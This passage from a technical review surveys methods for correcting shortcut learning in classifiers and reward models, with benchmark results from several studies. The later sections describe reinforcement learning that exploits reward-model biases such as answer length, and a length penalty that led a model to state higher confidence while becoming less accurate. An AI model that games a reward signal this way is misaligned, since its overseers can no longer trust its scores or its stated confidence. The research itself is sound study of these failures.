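Even with clean labels, most of an error set may come from outside the worst group. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, that group made up 19.1% of the errors on Waterbirds, 9.4% on CelebA, 7.8% on CivilComments and 2.2% on MultiNLI. Some of the other errors are useful, such as waterbirds on water. Others may be blurred or ambiguous examples unrelated to the shortcut.

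A control run can show whether the weak model contributes anything. The practitioner replaces each example the weak model got wrong with a random training example that has the same label, then trains the main model again. If worst-group accuracy stays the same, the benefit came from changing the balance of labels, and class reweighting would take less compute.

The opposite mistake is to give too little weight to easy examples that also show the core feature clearly. Varying the weights within a group can reduce this problem. In the optimal transport experiments, a waterbird pictured against both land and water got more weight than one on open water, although both count as aligned.

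### When lower average accuracy is worth accepting

Whether a drop in average accuracy matters depends on how often the shortcut will fail in use. On Waterbirds, ERM is right on about 98.6% of aligned images and 73.1% of conflicting ones, weighting each group by its share of the training set. The figures for Just Train Twice, combining the results of Liu and colleagues with the breakdown by Giannone and colleagues, are about 93.6% and 86.9%. If $q$ is the share of conflicting images in future data, Just Train Twice makes fewer errors overall when

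$$13.8\,q > 5.0\,(1-q)$$

which means when $q$ is above about 27%. In the training set, it is 5%. Below the threshold, the reason to prefer the main model has to be that errors on the worst group cost more than other errors, as they might when the groups are patients or job applicants.

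## When the methods help: independent comparisons

Most results so far come from researchers testing their own methods on datasets and settings they chose. In independent comparisons, using a weak model often gives little or no benefit over ordinary training (ERM), but it helps a great deal when the shortcut is strong and easy to learn and the labels are balanced.

### Twenty methods on twelve datasets

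In 2023, Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 methods developed by other researchers on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. For each method and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, chose the combination that did best on the validation set and ran it with three random seeds. When they had no group labels, they chose the combination with the highest worst-class accuracy.

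They distinguish four ways in which training data can differ from test data:

- **Spurious correlation:** an attribute such as the background predicts the label in training but not in the test. This is a shortcut in the sense used here.
- **Class imbalance:** some labels are much rarer than others in training.
- **Attribute imbalance:** some values of an attribute are rare in training, whatever the label.
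- **Unseen attributes:** the test contains attribute values, such as new backgrounds, that never occur in training.

The table averages their worst-group accuracies for the setting with no group labels. Several datasets have more than one kind of shift, but each dataset appears in only one row. The last column shows a network whose final layer they retrained with balanced classes.

| Kind of shift | Datasets | ERM | Just Train Twice | Learning from Failure | Class reweighting | Final layer retrained |
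|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift, CXRMultisite | 64.7% | 65.0% | 62.6% | 71.5% | 72.7% |
| Class imbalance | CivilComments, MIMICNotes, CheXpert | 61.8% | 65.1% | 46.6% | 72.3% | 75.3% |
| Attribute imbalance | MultiNLI, MIMIC-CXR | 67.5% | 65.0% | 59.8% | 65.6% | 66.8% |
| Unseen attributes | ImageNetBG, NICO++, Living17 | 46.5% | 45.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% | 47.5% |

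Yang and colleagues conclude that current methods improve on ERM under spurious correlation and class imbalance, but hardly at all under attribute imbalance or with unseen attributes. The two weak-model methods, Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure, did less well than one would expect from that conclusion. Just Train Twice gained 7.8 points on CXRMultisite and 2.1 on Waterbirds but lost 9.3 on CelebA. Its gain under class imbalance comes mainly from CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, where it raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 60.4%. Class reweighting reached 73.7% there without a weak model. Learning from Failure was below ERM in every row, and on CheXpert it scored 13.7%, with a standard deviation of almost 10 points.

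The search may have put Just Train Twice at a disadvantage. Even with group labels for validation, the method reached only 71.0% on Waterbirds, while Liu and colleagues reported 86.7%. The search covered the learning rate, the batch size, the length of the first stage and the number of copies, but not the penalty on parameter size, which Liu and colleagues had set very high on Waterbirds. On CelebA, the weak model had to train for at least 6,000 steps, which is more than two passes through the data, while Liu and colleagues had stopped after one. The benchmark therefore measures what the method achieves with a modest, general search, which may be less than it can do. But Idrissi and colleagues searched more widely and also found Just Train Twice less than a point above ERM on average.

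Methods that raise worst-group accuracy can lower precision, the share of examples given a label that really have it. On CelebA, reweighting the groups raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 89.7% but lowered precision on the less precise label (presumably "blond") from 76.4% to 63.2%. Yang and colleagues found the same trade-off across methods on other datasets. They consider it alarming for medical diagnosis, where a false positive or a false reassurance can do harm.

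### When conflicting examples are very rare

Delzer and Bender (2026) tested five correction methods with far fewer conflicting examples than the usual benchmarks contain. They used five image datasets:

- Squares, artificial images in which the label is the brightness of a small square and the shortcut is the brightness of the background.
- CelebA Smiling, with a watermark whose opacity follows the label.
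- CelebA Blond, with gender as the shortcut.
- Camelyon17, tissue samples to be checked for cancer, in which the colour of the image reveals the hospital.
- Follicles, microscope images of ovarian follicles, in which size is correlated with the stage of growth but does not define it.

For each of the first four datasets, they built one version with two rare groups and one with a single rare group. Each version had 800 training and 200 validation images, including eight training and two validation images from each rare group. They left the fifth, Follicles, unchanged. It is a natural dataset of 1,507 images and is less imbalanced. They trained one small network from scratch on each of the nine datasets and then applied every method to that network.

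The table shows test results averaged over the nine datasets. Methods that need group labels use the true ones. Average group accuracy weights the four groups equally.

| Method | What it does | Human input | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | – | – | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Final layer retrained | Fits the last layer to a balanced subset | Group labels | 68.8% | 35.8% |
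| Group DRO | Continues training on the groups with high loss | Group labels | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | Removes the shortcut's direction from the network's features | Group labels | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity to that direction | Group labels | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | Adds edited images to the training set | Judgements of edited images | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD (counterfactual knowledge distillation) had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets. It uses a generative model to edit an image until the network's prediction changes, and an expert then decides whether the true class has changed too. If the true class is the same, the edit probably altered the shortcut, and CFKD adds the edited image to the training set with its original label.

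CFKD, the study's best method, comes from a 2023 paper by Bender and others, apparently the same Bender who co-wrote the comparison, so the study is not an independent test of CFKD. CFKD also had a different kind of help, from a network trained on data with equal groups, which Delzer and Bender used in place of a human expert. The network judged four edited versions of every training and validation image, or about 4,000 images for most of the datasets. Even with this help, CFKD failed on one version of Camelyon17, where worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

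The two older methods were probably at a disadvantage. To give every method the same data, Delzer and Bender retrained the final layer on images from the original training set, usually 32 of them. The network already classified nearly all of these correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the layer barely changed. On Follicles, where 372 images were available and the network got only 81.6% of them right, retraining raised average group accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%. Delzer and Bender also applied group DRO to an already trained network, although it is normally used from the start of training.

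The study did not include Just Train Twice, Learning from Failure or any other method that trains on a weak model's errors. On seven of the nine datasets, the starting network classified every training image correctly, so its error set would have been empty unless training had stopped earlier. On each of the eight constructed datasets, even a perfect error set would have held only 8 or 16 images.

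Choosing settings was also unreliable. With two validation images in a rare group, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. On one version of CelebA Blond, Delzer and Bender applied P-ClArC at the first layer of the network because of the validation score, although an intermediate layer gave the best test accuracy.

They then tried to do without true group labels. They clustered heat maps of the image regions that influenced each prediction, and usually had to draw the boundaries between clusters by hand. This gave usable groups on only five of the nine datasets, and in one of those, only 20% of the images assigned to a rare group belonged to it. Some clusters were based on a black bar that happened to appear in a few images on Camelyon17, and on the background colour on CelebA Blond. When the rare groups are this small, methods that infer groups can therefore pick up an accidental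 pattern instead of the suspected shortcut.

### Chest X-rays from another hospital

A balanced test set made from the training hospitals shows whether a model still relies on the known shortcut, but not how well it will do at a new hospital. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested both in *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification*.

The training set combined 5,000 X-rays showing pneumonia from one American collection, MIMIC-CXR, with 5,000 healthy ones from another, NIH. It also included a small number of healthy X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and pneumonia X-rays from NIH, so that the source predicted the diagnosis in about 90%, 95% or 99% of cases. The external test used 400 pneumonia cases and 400 healthy ones from PadChest, a collection absent from training. Because all the test images come from one source, a model cannot separate the sick from the healthy by following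 the shortcut or by reversing it.

The results are AUC scores, the percent chance that a model ranks a random pneumonia case above a random healthy one. Guessing gives 50. The balanced score is the mean of the AUCs on aligned and conflicting examples. Each cell lists results for 90%, 95% and 99% alignment, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Balanced AUC, training sources | AUC on PadChest |
|---|---|---|
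| ERM | 63.9 / 59.2 / 52.0 | 71.6 / 68.6 / 60.8 |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 / 78.0 / 70.9 | 87.7 / 88.6 / 73.9 |
| Disentangled feature augmentation | 79.0 / 77.0 / 72.4 | 74.6 / 76.4 / 61.7 |
| Pseudo bias-balanced learning | 80.5 / 78.2 / 75.0 | 90.0 / 82.7 / 78.9 |
| Group DRO, true groups | 79.9 / 79.3 / 79.7 | 90.1 / 90.2 / 89.9 |

With 99% alignment, ERM had an AUC of 4.9 on conflicting examples, so it ranked the healthy patient above the sick one about 95% of the time. Learning from Failure raised the PadChest score by 16 to 20 points at the two lower levels of alignment, almost as much as group DRO did. At 99%, with only 100 conflicting images, it raised the score by 13 points but scored 16 points below group DRO.

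This is good evidence that a weak model can improve results at a new hospital, because Luo and colleagues did not invent Learning from Failure and had a reason to favour their own method, pseudo bias-balanced learning. Their method uses a weak model to guess each image's source, then corrects for how common each diagnosis is within that source. Learning from Failure still beat it on PadChest at 95% alignment. However, the task was easier than usual because the validation set contained equal numbers from every group and all the methods trained new final layers on the same fixed, pretrained features.

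Luo and colleagues observe that the external scores rise and fall with the balanced ones. Disentangled feature augmentation, which extends Learning from Failure by swapping features between the weak and main models, is an exception. At 99% alignment, it scored slightly higher than Learning from Failure on the balanced test but 12 points lower on PadChest, barely above ERM. A good score on a balanced test therefore doesn't guarantee a good score on data from a new source.

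The benefit nearly vanished when the shortcut was gender. The researchers collected 1,800 X-rays in which gender predicted a collapsed lung in 89% of cases, about the same strength as the weakest source correlation. ERM had a balanced AUC of 83.3 when most patients with a collapsed lung were men and 82.8 when most were women. Learning from Failure scored 83.1 and 83.2, and Group DRO scored only slightly higher, at 84.9 and 84.5. Gender was evidently a much less harmful shortcut than the source of the image, which fits the earlier finding that the strength of a correlation matters less than how easily a network can learn it.

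CXRMultisite, a dataset in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, has a shortcut like the one in the pneumonia experiment. About 90% of its pneumonia cases come from one hospital and 90% of its healthy cases from another. Learning from Failure did no better than ERM on it, with a worst-group accuracy of 50.1%, while class reweighting reached 61.4%. Only about 1.5% of these X-rays show pneumonia, whereas Luo and colleagues used classes of equal size. The studies also differ in their networks and tuning, but the contrast suggests that a weak model trained on very unequal classes may mostly learn to predict the more common label.

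Luo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Image Debiasing by Learning Adaptive Agreement from a Biased Council*, warn that methods like Learning from Failure can give so much weight to examples that conflict with the shortcut that the main model learns the shortcut in reverse. They instead train the main model to agree with the weak model where the weak model is right and disagree where it is wrong, so that examples that fit the shortcut keep some influence.

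The 2022 results may show signs of this problem. At 90% alignment, Learning from Failure had an AUC of 87.5 on conflicting examples but only 68.6 on aligned ones. However, Group DRO, which uses the true group labels, had almost the same difference, so the conflicting images may be easier to diagnose. The large gain on PadChest also shows that the main model had learned more than a reversed shortcut.

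### Whether the benchmarks agree

A method that does well on Waterbirds may do badly elsewhere. The table shows where four methods rank among the 17 that Yang and colleagues could test without group labels.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17th | 13th | 8th | 4th |
| Just Train Twice | 13th | 17th | 15th | 8th |
| Learning from Failure | 7th | 16th | 16th | 16th |
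| CVaR DRO | 6th | 10th | 9th | 17th |

Across all 17 methods, the rank correlation between any two of these benchmarks is between about −0.1 and 0.4, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Some of the disagreement is noise. On MultiNLI, for example, 14 of the methods score within about three points of one another, and repeated runs of a single method often differ by a point or two.

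The datasets also pose different problems. Yang and colleagues measure the strength of a shortcut by the normalised mutual information between the attribute $A$ and the label $Y$:

$$\frac{2\,I(A;Y)}{H(A)+H(Y)}$$

Here $I(A;Y)$ is how much information $A$ and $Y$ give about each other, and $H$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, of each. The result is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. It is 0.67 for Waterbirds, 0.11 for CelebA, 0.04 for MultiNLI and 0.02 for CivilComments. Waterbirds is the only one of the four where the shortcut nearly determines the label, so a method's success on it is weak evidence that the method will work on the text datasets.

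On NICO++, which is used to test unseen attributes, worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among about 350 combinations of object and setting, each with roughly 50 test images. One image can change a group's accuracy by about two percentage points, so small differences between methods on this dataset are weak evidence that one method is better.

### How much pretraining changes the picture

Better pretraining can remove much of the problem before any correction. Yang and colleagues started from versions of one image network, a vision transformer, pretrained on datasets of very different sizes. ImageNet-1K has 1.2 million photographs, ImageNet-21K has 14 million, and SWAG has 3.6 billion from Instagram, labelled by their hashtags. The table gives worst-group accuracy without group labels. The columns marked "retrained" show results after refitting the final layer to balanced data.

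| Pretraining data | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, Just Train Twice | Waterbirds, retrained | CheXpert, ERM | CheXpert, Just Train Twice | CheXpert, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 49.4% | 52.6% | 81.2% | 40.4% | 69.5% | 71.5% |
| ImageNet-21K | 69.9% | 73.8% | 88.9% | 47.5% | 69.7% | 71.3% |
| SWAG | 82.7% | 81.2% | 88.6% | 52.5% | 63.8% | 71.3% |

On Waterbirds, ERM scored 33 points higher with the largest collection than with the smallest, and its gap to the retrained network shrank from 32 points to 6. Just Train Twice added far less than 33 points with any collection, and with SWAG it did slightly worse than ERM.

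The gap on CheXpert narrowed less, from 31 points to 19. A network presumably learns more about birds than about X-rays from Instagram photographs. Pretraining also does not change the imbalance between CheXpert's labels, which is the dataset's main difficulty.

Results depend on more than the number of pretraining images. CLIP, an image network that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures, reached only 26.5% on Waterbirds with ERM and 44.4% with Just Train Twice. Supervised pretraining mostly did better than self-supervised pretraining, which uses no labels.

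More pretraining data did not help on CivilComments. RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but was pretrained on much more text, had a worst-group accuracy of 61.0% with ERM, compared with 65.6% for BERT. On MultiNLI, however, Izmailov and colleagues found that a bigger and better language model helped a lot. Just Train Twice helped most where ERM was weakest, raising GPT-2's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 14.7% to 49.0%. All these pretrained networks date from 2022 or earlier, so the results are only weak evidence about the much larger models in use in 2026.

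### Conditions and expected benefit

The benefits below are differences from ERM. The row on very rare conflicting examples gives results for group DRO because its source study did not test a weak-model method.

| Condition | Expected benefit | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, harmful shortcut, equal classes, 500 to 1,000 conflicting examples | Large: Learning from Failure gained 16 to 20 AUC points at a new hospital | Luo and colleagues, 2022, image source |
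| The same shortcut with 100 conflicting examples | Moderate: 13 points, well short of group DRO | Luo and colleagues, 2022, image source |
| Similar correlation, but a shortcut that does little harm | Almost none: between −0.2 and 0.4 AUC points | Luo and colleagues, 2022, gender |
| Very unequal classes | Uncertain, so try class reweighting first: 32 points on CheXpert, compared with 19 for Just Train Twice | Yang and colleagues |
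| An attribute value that is rare but only weakly related to the label | None: Just Train Twice lost 2.5 points on average | Yang and colleagues, MultiNLI and MIMIC-CXR |
| Attribute values absent from training | None: Just Train Twice lost 1.2 points on average | Yang and colleagues, three image datasets |
| Image network pretrained on billions of relevant photographs | Little or none: Just Train Twice lost 1.5 points | Yang and colleagues, Waterbirds with SWAG |
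| Eight training images in each rare group | Unknown for weak models; group DRO with true labels gained 26 points in worst-group accuracy on average but still reached only 48% | Delzer and Bender, mean of nine datasets, including the larger Follicles |

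## Use in language models and reward models

Most of the main models so far have been classifiers. A reward model instead scores a language model's answers, and developers train the language model to produce answers that score highly. A shortcut in the reward model therefore affects how the language model writes.

### How a preference for length arises

To train a reward model, developers ask people which of two answers to the same prompt is better. If $r(x,y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $y^+$ the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected one, the loss is

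$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

The reward model is a two-label classifier whose logit is the difference between the scores it gives two responses. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

Answer length is a well-documented shortcut. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used preference data from the AI company Anthropic, in which people preferred the longer answer in 58% of test pairs. An ordinary reward model built on Gemma2-9B, a language model with nine billion parameters, agreed with people on 80.9% of the pairs where they preferred the longer answer, but on only 47.6% of the pairs where they preferred the shorter one. The correlation between length and preference is much weaker than the 95% in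 Waterbirds, so there are plenty of conflicting examples to learn from.

Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because the language model can raise its score by adding words. In *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), a seven-billion-parameter language model's answers became 34% longer on average after training with an ordinary reward model. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work reporting that a reward based on length alone can reproduce most of the improvement from existing reward models.

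### Residual fitting for reward models

Residual fitting carries over directly, because a reward model is a classifier of pairs. If $\Delta_{\text{main}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{weak}}$ are the two models' score differences, the combined probability that people prefer $y^+$ is

$$\sigma(\Delta_{\text{main}} + \Delta_{\text{weak}})$$

When the weak model already favours longer answers, the main model gains little by learning the same preference.

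Shen and colleagues introduced a product of experts for length bias in 2023. Their main reward model had seven billion parameters and their weak one 560 million. They used three further measures to direct the weak model towards length:

- They gave it a higher learning rate, which tends to favour simple patterns.
- They added random noise to its representation of each word, which obscures the meaning of an answer but not its length.
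- They trained the two models together, then used only the main one to train the language model.

Their published formula takes logarithms of the scores, which can be negative, so anyone reimplementing the method would probably need the form above.

With this reward model, the language model's answers grew 14% longer instead of 34%. Human judges preferred them to the answers from ordinary training 57.5% of the time, counting ties as half, and GPT-4 did so 59.6% of the time. The correlation between reward and length fell but did not disappear. For reward models built on BLOOMZ, for example, it fell from 0.39 to 0.24. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they used few human evaluations and only two datasets.

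A test of different model sizes gives a reason to keep the weak model small. A weak model with 560 million parameters predicted 56.4% of human preferences correctly, about the same as always choosing the longer answer. One with 7.1 billion parameters predicted 66.7% correctly, so it had learned more than a preference for length. Training the main model on what this larger weak model gets wrong could make the main model lose some of that useful knowledge.

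### A model that sees only length

Zhao and colleagues rule out this problem by giving the weak model nothing except the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the answer. Their method has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary reward model, including its length bias.
2. Train a small network to predict that model's rewards from length alone.
3. Continue training the reward model on human preferences, with a penalty on the correlation between its rewards and the small network's predictions. Alternate between updating the two models every eight steps.

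The third step penalises correlation instead of adding the two models' outputs, but the small network still serves as a weak model. The curve it fitted rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens and then flattened or fell slightly. A fixed penalty per token would therefore overcorrect long answers.

The table compares the method with an ordinary reward model, a fixed length penalty, and ODIN, which has separate outputs for length and quality. All the reward models use Gemma2-9B. The last two columns show results after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The reward model's scores determined which answer in each pair was preferred. The win rate is how often GPT-4 rated the trained model's answers above the starting model's, adjusted for length.

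| Reward model | Accuracy, longer answer preferred | Accuracy, shorter answer preferred | Win rate | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.9% | 47.6% | 57.4% | 267 |
| Length penalty | 79.4% | 51.8% | 57.8% | 250 |
| ODIN | 76.8% | 56.7% | 58.0% | 214 |
| Length-only network | 69.1% | 66.4% | 59.5% | 189 |

Accuracy on conflicting pairs rose by almost 19 points, while overall accuracy changed little, from 66.4% to 67.3%. With another language model, Qwen2.5-7B, the win rate rose from 58.6% to 62.2%. Zhao and colleagues point out that people often have good reasons to prefer a more detailed answer, so removing all correlation with length may go too far.

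### Correcting the scores after training

Huang and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged and correct its scores. They assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a term that depends only on length:

$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(\text{length of } y)$$

They estimate $b$ by fitting a smooth curve to the scores of many answers of different lengths, giving more weight to answers of similar length. They then subtract the curve from each score. Suppose a long answer scores 2.3 and a short one 1.8, while the curve gives 2.0 and 1.2 at those lengths. The corrected scores are 0.3 and 0.6, so the short answer now ranks higher.

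The correction assumes that length and true quality are unrelated across the scored answers. If longer answers are better on average, the curve includes that difference, and subtracting the curve removes it. Residual fitting makes a similar assumption.

The correction, combined with a fixed length penalty, raised scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by an average of 3.1 points across 33 reward models, and the largest drop was about one point. When Huang and colleagues used corrected rewards for DPO, length-adjusted win rates rose by about 9.5 points for Llama-3-8B and 7 points for Gemma2-9B. Zhao and colleagues did not include this method or the product of experts in their comparison, so it is unclear which of the three works best. Correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor, which is a good reason to try correction first.

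Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) later found a weakness in the correction when they applied it to five reward models in *Reward Bias Substitution*. On the prompts of AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them the new correlation was stronger than the original one. On mathematics problems, all five favoured longer answers.

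One curve for all prompts can miss these differences. Because a language model learns mainly from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, anyone using the correction should measure the correlation within prompts as well as across them.

### What removing format effects fixes

A reward model can also respond to formatting. Weon and Kang (2026) tested this in *When Residualization Helps an Audit* using short programs, which can be run to check whether they are correct. For each of 353 programming problems, they made a correct and a buggy solution, each with and without explanatory comments. They used a regression to predict the rewards from formatting features, then subtracted the predictions from the actual rewards.

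| Effect on the reward | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Adding comments to correct code | +0.083 | −0.041 |
| Adding comments to buggy code | +0.154 | +0.035 |
| Correct rather than buggy, no comments | +0.158 | +0.160 |
| Correct rather than buggy, with comments | +0.087 | +0.084 |

Correction reduced the effects of comments until they were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and left the preference for correct code unchanged. When correct code without comments competed with buggy code with comments, the reward model originally chose the correct version 50.7% of the time, no better than guessing. Correction raised this only to 58.6%, so the model was still poor at judging code after the shortcut was removed.

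Correcting for length alone made the problem worse, increasing the effect of adding descriptive comments to correct code from 0.08 to 0.62. This happened because the reward model gave higher scores for that kind of comment but lower scores for a single bare comment line. The full correction did not transfer reliably to three other styles of edit. It overcorrected one effect, reduced another and increased the third.

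The code experiment is also a favourable case because comments were equally common in correct and buggy solutions, so subtracting their effect removed no information about correctness. In natural data, comments and correctness are often related. Weon and Kang applied the same procedure to a model that scores whether a sentence answers a question. AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.88 on sentences that a predictor using only surface features got wrong, but fell from 0.93 to 0.84 over all sentences. They recommend reporting corrected scores as a diagnostic alongside the original scores, never as a replacement.

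Newer models may need less correction. On a similar task, surface features explained 31% of the variation in an older model's scores but only 3% in Claude Haiku 4.5's. Four such tests of recent models all gave low values, but four tests are too few to show a general trend.

### When another bias replaces the first

Like classifiers, reward models can move from one shortcut to another, and reinforcement learning may then exploit the second. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, with an existing reward model, subtracting up to eight points of reward per 100 tokens. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

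| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have considered the penalty a success. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or factual accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage.

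Lamparth and colleagues explain the damage by saying that a length penalty discourages hedging and that reward models tend to favour confident answers. The experiment is weaker evidence for this explanation than for the damage, because pressure to be brief could also have lowered accuracy directly. It also tested only a fixed penalty on one small model, so residual fitting might not have the same effect.

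Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful substitution. In their proof, four starting language models share the same reward model and test results, but training leads to different outcomes because the models write different kinds of answers. A developer therefore has to train a language model with the corrected rewards, or at least use them to select its answers, and then measure other biases too. The researchers suggest tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

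None of the 30 published corrections surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. Five lowered true quality in at least one setting. Twelve improved it, but their developers did not report enough about other biases. The remaining 13 lacked a measurement of true quality after optimisation.

### Planted shortcuts in language models

Large language models can still learn shortcuts planted in their fine-tuning data. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) added misleading correlations to 10% or 90% of the training data for mathematics, instruction following and questions about documents. Performance often dropped at 90%. None of the three training methods they compared, including supervised fine-tuning and DPO, was best in every case.

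Few studies have directly tested weak-model methods on such tasks. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares Just Train Twice with other methods on three artificial reasoning tasks. Just Train Twice scored 67.9 for accuracy and 19.0 for robustness, compared with 68.8 and 19.4 for ordinary training. Simple data filtering scored 74.7 and 54.6.

Despite the paper's title, the network had only 3.2 million parameters, fewer than the weak model that Sanh and colleagues used in 2020. The training labels also followed the shortcut in 70% of examples and the true rule in only 30%, so most labels were wrong where the two disagreed. This is a different problem from having few conflicting examples with correct labels. The result is weak evidence of how Just Train Twice would perform on a large pretrained model.

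Recent methods for large models mostly detect or remove shortcuts without a weak model. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, edit answers without changing their meaning and give a preference pair less weight if the edits change the reward model's output. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, keep only the largest components of the change that fine-tuning made to a model's parameters. On CivilComments, this reduced the accuracy gap caused by the shortcut by up to a factor of five and lowered accuracy by less than two points. Sun and Troitskii describe the evidence as preliminary.

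Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, correct a model's predictions without access to its parameters. Under the independence assumption behind the product of experts, the model's log-odds for a yes-or-no label $Y$ are the sum of a core term and a term for the shortcut $s$:

$$\lambda(s) = \log\frac{P(s \mid Y=1)}{P(s \mid Y=0)}$$

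A second language model rewrites each text with every possible value of the shortcut, for example by changing the gender in a biography when the task is to identify the person's occupation. The method then averages the predictions across these versions.

Suppose the core feature alone gives a label a probability of 80%, one gender is nine times as common with that label as with the other, and the reverse holds for the other gender. The two versions of the text, one for each gender, then get 97% and 31%, which average to 64%. The average no longer depends on the original gender, but it is less confident than the 80% from the core feature alone. Better weights can correct this. On two classification tasks with six language models, the method often came close to fine-tuning on balanced data. It works only if the shortcut is known and a model can edit it without changing anything else.

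The best evidence for weak-model methods at this scale is still the work on length bias, where residual fitting helped a seven-billion-parameter reward model. The researchers already knew about that shortcut, so they could design the weak model around it. Whether a general-purpose weak model can find unknown shortcuts in large language models is largely untested.

Byrd and Lipton observed that example weights lose their effect as training continues, but this may matter less here because Zhao and colleagues trained their reward models for only one pass through the data.
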